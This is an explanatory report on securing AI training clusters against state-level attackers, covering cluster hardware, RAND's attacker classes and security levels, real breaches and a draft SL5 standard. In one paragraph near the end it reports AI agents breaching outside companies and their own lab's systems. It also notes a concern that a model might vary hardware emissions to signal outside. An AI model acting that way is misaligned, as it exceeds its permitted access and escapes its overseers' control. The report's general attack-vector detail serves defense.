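# Securing Large AI Training Clusters: Hardware and Software Verification Against State-Level Attackers

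## What a training cluster contains and what has to be protected

A training cluster consists of thousands of accelerators that fast networks join into one machine for training an AI model. Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training produces model weights, the numbers that a model learns. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, which gives foreign intelligence services a reason to steal them. A rival state might instead want to corrupt the weights or stop the training run. States that had agreed to limit AI training would want proof that the others were complying. The cluster's hardware and the paths its data take determine what a defender or an inspector can check.

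The largest sites draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates their power capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 second, with about 946. San Diego averages about 800. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

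Operators can divide a site among jobs and customers, so a site is not necessarily one cluster. Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test on about 98,000 GPUs, is a better guide to the size of a single job.

### The four zones

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing environment of an AI data center into four zones.

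- The computing zone holds the accelerators. Preprocessing of data, training and the running of finished models all happen here.
- The data storage zone holds raw data, processed data and saved models, on several tiers of storage that trade speed against cost.
- The access zone is the door. Users and administrators log in through it, datasets come in through it, and if the site also serves a model to customers, their requests arrive here at a gateway.
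- The management zone holds the machines that schedule jobs, configure servers, manage identities and keep logs. The security team works from here.

The weights are in the first two zones, and anyone stealing them over the network has to move them out through the access zone. The risk from the management zone is less obvious, because its machines may never handle the weights but they control the machines that do. The draft leaves out the fence, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff, all of which a state-level attacker would consider.

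### Inside one server

In NVIDIA's rack-sized systems, a server is a flat tray that slides into the rack. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, one GB300 tray has two ordinary processors (CPUs), four GPUs, four network cards for training traffic, another card for storage and administration, a 2 TB boot drive, and eight 4 TB drives that keep data close to the chips. The CPUs run the operating system and feed the GPUs. During training, the weights are stored in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as each GPU's processor.

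The motherboard also carries a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), through which administrators control the server remotely. On the DGX B300, an eight-GPU server, the BMC has its own network port and offers remote keyboard, video, mouse and storage, according to NVIDIA. Anyone who takes over the BMC can therefore do most of what a person at the machine with a keyboard and a USB stick could do. The BMC works independently of the main operating system, and as Guo and Tomlinson point out, it can change boot settings and install firmware.

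Firmware is low-level software that is stored in a device and runs beneath the operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.12.1* has about twenty entries for a single server, each with its own version number. They include the BMC, the code that starts the CPU, the switches that join chips inside the server, the drives and even the power supplies. Broadcom, Intel, Delta, LiteON and Micron all make parts on the list. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to these sites, because malicious firmware survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. Operators can check that a firmware file is the one the vendor issued, but they can't easily find out everything it does, because vendors mostly ship firmware without its source code.

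### Links within and between racks

GPU clusters typically have a two-level network. Inside a GB300 rack, 18 trays holding a total of 72 GPUs connect through nine switch trays over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range link. Each GPU can exchange up to 1.8 terabytes a second with the others, and the rack as a whole can carry 130 terabytes a second (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*). NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin rack also has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

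Traffic between servers or racks travels over InfiniBand or high-speed Ethernet, usually with one network card per GPU, as *DMuon-2* (2026) describes. Both use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine's network card write directly into another machine's memory without involving the operating system in the transfer. This makes transfers fast, but security software in the operating system can monitor little of the traffic.

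A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often doesn't fit in one building. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta joins racks into zones, zones into a building, and several nearby buildings into one network. Compared with a message within a rack, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone, 15 times as long to reach another zone, and 30 times as long to reach another building. Engineers therefore keep the most frequent communication within short distances and use the links between buildings only for traffic that is less sensitive to delay. The main security consequence is that some traffic runs through cables outside the buildings.

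Operators also separate networks by purpose. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster with two physically separate networks, one for exchanges between GPUs and one for datasets, saved models and management. The builders separated them to keep storage traffic from slowing down training. This also helps the defender, because a network that carries only GPU-to-GPU traffic needs no route to the outside world. BMCs usually sit on another network, which connects to the management zone.

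### One training step

A large model does not fit on one GPU. A group of GPUs, a replica, holds one complete copy in slices, and the cluster runs several replicas side by side on different data. Salpekar and colleagues settled on 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs. Before training, other programs have already cut the text into tokens, short pieces that the model handles as numbers. One step then takes about 20 seconds and goes like this:

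1. Each replica takes its own batch of data and runs it forward through the model, which gives predictions and a measure of how wrong they are.
2. It works backward from the error to a gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error.
3. GPUs that hold the same slice in different replicas add their gradients together.
4. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, changes the weights. Every replica ends the step with the same model.

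The third item is where the network earns its price. In Meta's version, the GPUs that hold the same slice form a ring of N members, one from each replica, and each cuts its gradient into N portions. They pass portions to their neighbors, each adding its own numbers on the way, and after N − 1 passes every GPU holds the finished sum of one portion. Another N − 1 passes hand the finished portions round. The amounts are large. When Raffi and colleagues modeled a Llama model of 70 billion parameters cut into 32 slices, each GPU brought 4.4 gigabytes to this exchange. (A parameter is one learned number, so 70 billion of them at two bytes each, divided by 32, gives just that.)

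Because everyone adds everyone else's numbers, a wrong number from one machine can end up in every copy of the model.

Meta's system writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour at that pace. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, the optimizer's working numbers and the position in the data; *MoFa* (2025) also includes the seeds of the random number generators. After a full restart, training resumes from the last checkpoint. When only one replica has failed, it instead fetches the current state from the healthy replicas, which copy it into CPU memory and send it over HTTP, the protocol used for web pages.

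At any given moment, there are roughly 10 to 20 complete copies of the weights in GPU memory and at least one in storage. During a recovery, there may be another in CPU memory and in transit over the network. The extra copies keep the run going when machines fail, but they also give an attacker more places to steal the weights from.

### Secrecy, integrity, availability

Security engineers group their goals into confidentiality (secrecy), integrity and availability. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, applies the same categories to models and the hardware they run on.

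Secrecy covers the weights first. Training commonly uses number formats of two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters takes up

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 TB.

A 2-terabyte weight file would just about fill the boot drive of one GB300 tray. In the AMD cluster, where a server reaches storage at about 200 gigabits a second, the file would cross the network in 80 seconds. Storing each number in one byte instead of two halves the size. A full checkpoint is considerably larger because it also contains the optimizer's numbers, but a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need those.

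A cluster also contains the training methods, which include the model's architecture, the training code, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Banerjee and colleagues count architecture and hyperparameters among the secret assets, along with the weights and the training data. The methods are tiny compared with the weights and data. A learning rate fits in a text message, so a defense that relies on the weights being too large to smuggle out does not protect it.

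Integrity means that the model is what its makers intended. An attacker could alter the data, the code or the weights. Hardware faults can also damage a model through silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result and reports no error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two. In one case at Meta, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million, and engineers used the position of those parameters to find the faulty server. In the same run, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, and the investigations took from hours to days. A saboteur would choose a smaller, less conspicuous change than a jump of ten million.

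Availability means that the cluster keeps running. It is probably the easiest of the three to attack, since a site that needs hundreds of megawatts and heavy cooling cannot be hidden. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that regional outages resulted when Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Attackers can also disrupt power and cooling through the computers that control them.

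### Why ordinary data center security is not enough

Large training clusters fail often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Salpekar and colleagues put the rate for 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 of those minutes, leaving as little as 8 for training, or 44% of the time. Letting healthy replicas continue without the failed one raised that share to 80%.

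In an ordinary company, a server that crashes for no clear reason might prompt a security investigation. In a training cluster, it has to trigger an automatic restart. Sabotage that looks like a hardware fault is therefore easily hidden among real faults, and every replacement part is another chance to bring in a compromised one. Security checks also take time away from training. A check that added five minutes to every full restart would use up more than half of the 8 minutes that remained.

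The defender also cannot inspect all the traffic inside the cluster. The links in one GB300 rack can move 130 terabytes a second, equivalent to 65 models of a trillion parameters each, and a large cluster has hundreds or thousands of racks. Guo and Tomlinson say that speed and complexity make monitoring and real-time detection so hard at this scale. Full inspection is plausible only at the edges, where much less data should be passing.

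### Hashes, signatures and the meanings of "verification"

If nobody can watch everything, much depends on checking things before and after they run. A few tools recur.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a function computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether their 2 TB copies of the weights match by comparing 32 bytes. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature from the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file, though the signature does not show whether the file is any good.

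A root of trust is a hardware component that the rest of the machine relies on from the start. It holds keys and checks the first code that runs, which can then check the next piece. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates so that neither the operating system nor the machine's operator can read what runs inside. Confidential computing means running a workload in one.

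"Verification" has at least four meanings in this field, and people do not always say which one they mean.

- Inspecting a part. Someone examines a network card, perhaps under X-ray, and compares it with the design or with a sample they trust.
- Attesting loaded code. The card sends a signed report of its identity and of the hashes of its firmware, and a server compares these with a list of approved versions.
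- Proving a design correct. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a design or program meets a written specification, for example that the card's start-up code never accepts an unsigned file.
- Checking a claim about a workload. A company or state (the prover) declares what its cluster computed, and an outsider (the verifier) tests the declaration without taking the prover's word for it, for example by running part of the computation again.

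Passing one of these checks is little evidence of passing the others. A genuine card can run altered firmware. Firmware that matches the approved hash can contain a mistake that was already there when the vendor signed it, and a proof covers only what is written into the specification. A cluster could pass the first three checks on every card while training a model that its owner never declared. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend "verification-by-design", a looser idea than any of the four, which means including testing, monitoring and compliance checks in a data center's design from the earliest stages.

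## Deciding which attackers to plan for

Nobody can run every check on every part of a cluster, so a defender first has to decide which attackers the checks should stop. Well-configured commercial products are almost enough to keep out amateurs, but defending against an intelligence service affects whom a company hires, where it buys its chips and how freely its researchers can work.

Laboratories and their critics mostly make this choice using the scheme in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), lists 38 ways of getting at model weights, estimates how often each class would succeed with each, and defines five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The scheme covers only the theft of weights, not sabotage, outages or the theft of training methods. RAND chose the weights because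 they contain the result of everything else a laboratory spends money on. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, the cost of which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

### Five classes of attacker

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
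|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
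| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that top states care about most |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in several of them. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A security team therefore has to ask how much effort China, for example, would put into attacking this particular cluster, because asking only whether the team can keep China out is too vague.

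States differ from criminals in more than money. Attackers in the top two classes have legal cover, can intercept communications, and employ people who recruit informants or break into buildings. OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders, although a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, but the measures only partly overlap. To claim SL3, a company therefore has to defend against its own staff even if it fears only criminals.

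The budgets also understate what states can do. An outsider might estimate that a way of breaking into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less.

### How RAND's experts estimated the odds

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four more had worked at such companies. The rest came from government, the security industry and research on insider threats. RAND used the interviews and published cases to compile a list of attack vectors, the ways an attacker could get in. It included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

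The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- hard-to-get access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery

The experts then estimated each class's chance of success with each vector on a five-point scale, in steps of 20 percentage points from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). They revised the scores over several rounds and debated them in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores roughly reflect the center of the experts' opinions, with adjustments by RAND where known attacks contradicted an expert's claim.

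Each percentage is RAND's estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 protection. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them. The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to try. If a vector targets a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the company has that defense.

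These are eleven of the 38 rows in RAND's table:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a flaw unknown to the vendor (a zero-day) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Planting portable devices, such as a rigged USB cable | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
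| Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired (candidate placement) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading secrets from emissions and other side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Imitating a model from its answers (distillation) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
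| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Across the table's 38 vectors, amateurs score 1 on 28 and never more than 3. Top-priority state operations (OC5) score 5 on 20 vectors and below 3 on only two, military takeover and deliberate backdoors in the access control system. Disconnecting a network helps a great deal against OC4 but much less against OC5. The row on less secure copies is especially relevant to training clusters, which keep many copies of the weights.

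A score of 1 also offers less comfort than it seems to. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 20%, the top of the lowest band, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89%. If *p* is 5%, the chance is still 40%. Real attempts on one company are not independent, because the defender learns from some of them and a problem that stops one attacker may stop the next. But a state that can run over 100 OC4 operations a year can make many attempts.

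I would trust the left side of the table more than the right, as RAND's own account of the interviews suggests.

The experts largely agreed about digital break-ins and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed much more about physical attacks, supply chains, human intelligence and anything at OC4 or OC5, the entries that matter most for defending against a state. Their estimates probably understate the threat, because many of the national security experts told RAND that most well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

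### A worked example: the planted employee

An intelligence service could train an engineer and have her apply for a job at an AI laboratory. RAND calls this candidate placement and scores it 1-1-1-3-5 for five classes of attacker, from least to most capable. It estimates that an amateur or a criminal syndicate has at most a one-in-five chance of success, while a standard state operation succeeds about half the time and a top-priority one more than 80% of the time.

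RAND puts a defense in the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1. For planted employees, the first such attacker is OC4, so defenses against them first appear at SL4. These defenses include an advanced insider-threat program and occasional tests of employees' integrity. A laboratory can reach SL3 without them.

That laboratory would have some protection, because the agent, once hired, would face the same controls as any other insider. SL3 restricts who can reach the weights and makes authorized users work through software that limits copying. The 80% figure describes a company at SL1, so it would overstate her chances. But SL3 is designed for opponents with an insider's access and limited resources, and this agent has the support of an intelligence service.

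The right security level therefore depends on the attacker's motive as well as its capability. A laboratory needs SL4 if a state would treat it as one of a hundred or so standard operations, and SL5 if it is among the state's few top priorities. At SL5, RAND adds supervised access for everyone, which works even when vetting has failed to identify a spy.

RAND counts eight attack vectors that are likely infeasible for the lower three classes of attacker but feasible for states, though its table lists nine. They include side channels, armed break-ins and getting past a site's physical access controls. A company that has only defended itself against criminals may not have prepared for any of them.

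### What the security levels require

RAND defines each level by what a system at that level can thwart. An SL3 system, for example, can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND uses weaker wording for SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. For each level, RAND also gives a benchmark, a list of measures it considers roughly the minimum.

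- **SL1** relies mostly on commercial security products, multifactor authentication and access logs.
- **SL2** applies the basics everywhere, restricts the weights to monitored servers and brings in outside testers. It does not cover insiders.
- **SL3** reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights, on the assumption that an attacker may already be inside. It calls for two independent layers of security.
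- **SL4** stops relying on software alone at critical points. It adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing and a total of four independent layers.
- **SL5** isolates the stored weights from outside networks, requires formal verification of key hardware and calls for eight layers.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and expected laboratories to need help from national security agencies. A separate SL5 standard now gives more detailed requirements.

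Extra protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A laboratory can patch every server and still lose its weights to a bribed administrator. The higher security levels also slow research, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether the added security was worth the delay. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

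### What attackers have done so far

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, reported no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Those leaks involved copies the companies had already shared with outsiders, so they are poor evidence of how well a training cluster resists a break-in.

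The lack of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence of safety, because companies do not always disclose intrusions. According to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed technical details of their models, and the company kept this from the public for more than a year. OpenAI told its employees and board but did not contact the FBI. The forum was separate from other internal systems, and the hacker did not obtain logins for the rest of the company.

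The closest later case is at Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers. Criminals breached it twice in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In the later breach, they attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, then used it to reach those machines and run their own workload. They obtained datasets and "other AI-related data", but the company did not report that they stole weights. The route matches RAND's vector for services that a company uses, on which OC3 attackers score 4.

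In January 2026, a US federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied files about the chips, servers and software in Google's AI data centers to a personal account while developing ties with Chinese technology companies. Ding didn't need a zero-day because his job gave him access. He took knowledge of how to build and run a training cluster, rather than a model.

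Rivals can gain some of a model's abilities without entering the cluster. In distillation, they send a model large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. Just Security reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extract large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface. It describes disclosures from February 2026 as evidence of industrial-scale distillation. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced plans on April 6, 2026 to share information about such efforts. The US National Security Agency (NSA), FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about distillation in September 2026.

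RAND's 2024 scores for distillation, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, now look low, though the disclosures are better evidence of how often people try it than of how much capability they gain. RAND did note that this entry might change quickly. Inspecting hardware, checking firmware and isolating the weights do nothing to stop distillation, because attackers send their queries through the public interface. The defenses are limiting accounts and monitoring queries.

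Attackers can also disrupt a data center without stealing anything, as Iran did in March 2026 when its strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf caused regional outages. RAND's physical vectors, including armed break-in and military takeover, are all ways of reaching the weights, so a site could meet the SL5 benchmark and still be an easy target for a drone. An operator that needs the cluster to keep running has to plan for such strikes separately. Sabotage of the training itself, for example through poisoned data, also needs separate planning.

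### Secrets small enough to remember

The Ding case and the OpenAI forum both involved knowledge that a thief can use without the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to this kind of theft. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories and defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker.

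Weights are large files, so a defender can count the copies and limit how fast data leaves. An insight, by contrast, may exist in source code, a chat message, a slide and the heads of thirty people at once, and a spy can steal it through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their defenses around compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight.

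The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company security and need-to-know rules. ISL3 adds formal classification, separate network segments and controls on insiders. At ISL4 and ISL5, a laboratory might need isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years and require government support.

That is a heavy burden in a field where researchers make progress by talking to each other, and the authors do not recommend that every laboratory accept it. They leave each organization to decide which insights are worth protecting and against whom. A laboratory could sensibly choose a lower security level for its insights than for its weights, because a thief who has only the insights still needs the chips, data and money to train a model. This argument is much weaker against a rival state that already has large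 clusters.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined how the two companies protect their models, as saying that neither was "even fully" at SL3.

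Anthropic disputed the account, saying that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). This is a serious limitation, since many SL3 measures are invisible from outside. But Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report, as Faisal describes it, supports a similar conclusion. The company treated sophisticated insiders and states using novel chains of zero-days as outside the scope of its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer had good enough security for its most capable models. Each company's exact security level is uncertain, but neither appears to claim to be ready for a determined state.

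A laboratory also has to include its own AI models among the insiders it plans for, because an agent that works inside a cluster starts with an insider's access. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents breached another company, Hugging Face, and also got into OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organizations during testing, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

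### Can any level stop a state?

Some of RAND's experts thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough against any attacker. Given such wide disagreement, a skeptic can reasonably ask what a laboratory gets for the enormous cost of SL5.

A security level describes how much an attack costs, and raising that cost helps even if it never becomes prohibitive. By RAND's definitions, a state that fails with a standard operation and escalates to a top-priority one needs about ten times as many people and a hundred times the budget. It can do this only a handful of times, so it has to weigh the laboratory against every other target it badly wants. An attack that takes years is also worth less when models become outdated quickly. The weakness of this argument is that nobody outside an intelligence service knows the real costs, and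 states can spread the cost of their tools over many operations.

The other common complaint is that numbered levels encourage box-ticking. RAND acknowledges that overly specific requirements can distract an organization from its actual weaknesses, and says that its benchmarks are not a compliance regime. The benchmarks also include measures that are hard to satisfy with paperwork alone. At SL3, an elite outside team with access to the designs and code attacks the system, and at SL4, testers try to steal the weights. A laboratory that claims a level needs results from such tests to show that the measures it bought work.

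Defenders of a cluster that trains frontier models should plan for at least OC4, and the case for planning for OC5 is growing. According to Daily Sabah, the NSA said in December 2026 that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other US officials said that the risk was not immediate and widespread. If a model could help an intelligence service read its rivals' communications, the service would likely make it a top-priority target.

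RAND generally recommends that a laboratory complete one security level before investing in the next, rather than start with the most exotic defenses, because an attacker will use a stolen password if one is available. It makes an exception for laboratories that must climb several levels within a few years, because they may have to begin the slowest measures early. In a new cluster, those measures include the site layout, network connections and choice of hardware suppliers, all of which are expensive to change once the machines are running.

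## Isolating the site and limiting what data can leave

RAND defined SL5 by the attackers it should stop and only outlined how to achieve it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds detail, with requirements for networks, buildings, staff and suppliers. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026), and laboratories are not required to follow it.

Members of the SL5 Task Force wrote the draft. The task force started in March 2025 as a project within a US non-profit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It had around 40 members that May, according to Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025). By the time of the draft, its technical track alone had 100 members, including security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data center operators. The writers thank OpenAI's security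 chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but note that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

### Why the standard starts with slow measures

The Task Force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is long enough to bring in outside testers but too short to put up a shielded building or redesign a chip. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years, such as construction, hardware purchases and staff vetting. For example, a laboratory that wants specific security features in its accelerators has to ask the vendor while the chip is still being designed.

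The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls that many high-security organizations already use. Many of the catalog's entries contain blanks for the organization to fill in. One requires access control vestibules (spaces between two sets of interlocking doors) at locations the organization chooses. The overlay sets those locations as every entrance and exit of the protected areas and adds a few lines of guidance. It does this for 43 controls. Organizations that already follow the catalog can see at once what SL5 adds.

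A laboratory that met all 43 would still fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary. They plan to map the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6 to SL5 in later versions.

### A network inside a network

The standard calls for an air gap, meaning the laboratory's SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. Within the SL5 network, smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves hold the systems with direct access to the protected weights.

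| | Weight enclave | Rest of the SL5 network |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Training, running and fine-tuning protected models, studying their internals | Research experiments, ordinary development, lower-risk models |
| Code | Only tested and signed code | Untested code allowed in confined machines |
| Location | One physical facility per enclave | Several data centers and offices |
| Data going out | Hardware limit on the rate; larger transfers on encrypted drives | Encrypted links to other SL5 sites only |

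The division is meant to keep research moving by letting people, or AI models doing research, try out new code outside the enclave without waiting for a full review. Inside, the machines run only programs that have been tested and signed, and the standard also bans interactive coding. A researcher who notices something odd in a model's internals can't open a session to investigate. She has to write the analysis, get it tested and signed, submit it and wait for the output, then repeat the process if the result raises another question. For exploratory work, this could be one of the most burdensome rules in the standard. The protection also depends on how good the testing is, because unsafe code can still be signed if the tests miss the problem.

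The air gap also prevents a laboratory from selling access over the internet to any model it has designated for SL5, since nothing on the SL5 network may be publicly accessible. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose best models are valuable mostly for the research they do in-house.

The site still has to take in outside data, and attackers can plant material in it that corrupts a model. Under the standard, all outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from internal systems, where automated tools screen it and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, but they still require the screening, along with spending on better methods.

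An air gap is only a partial defense, and RAND's experts expected it to be much less effective against a top-priority state operation than against a standard one. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists both digital access to air-gapped networks and signals that leak from equipment as routes to a model's weights.

Where the SL5 network covers several sites, traffic between them passes through at least two encryptors in a row, made by different companies. The NSA calls this the Rule of Two. If each product had a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both did would be

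0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

The standard defines "different suppliers" only as different manufacturers, so two products could meet that definition and still share a cryptographic library or a chip, in which case they would not be independent. To get the full benefit, a buyer would have to check for shared components further down the supply chain. The encryptors must also pass validation at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware and software. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them.

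### The building

The standard applies a subset of the physical security rules in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, which covers rooms where US agencies handle sensitive intelligence, to "Red Zones". These zones include every place with network access to protected information, including offices.

A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that also muffles sound. The zone has no windows unless a safety code requires them. Electronic equipment gives off radio signals and disturbs its power supply in ways that can reveal what it is processing, so builders must shield the zone and condition its power. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its material.

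Racks in a weight enclave get their own shielding, which has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Besides eavesdroppers, Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with the outside. They have not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels, which affects cost because power and cooling for a rack of accelerators have to pass through the shield.

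The laboratory's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, decides whether the building passes. Government rooms of this kind need government accreditation, and the draft lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Self-certification looks like a weak point because an officer who fails a finished building delays the employer's training run, and nobody outside the company has to see the inspection report.

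### The staff

The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights.

Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the long disclosure form the US government uses for security clearances. Higher levels add checks and restrictions. At SenL-3, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel, and investigators interview them and their references. SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after a person leaves. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

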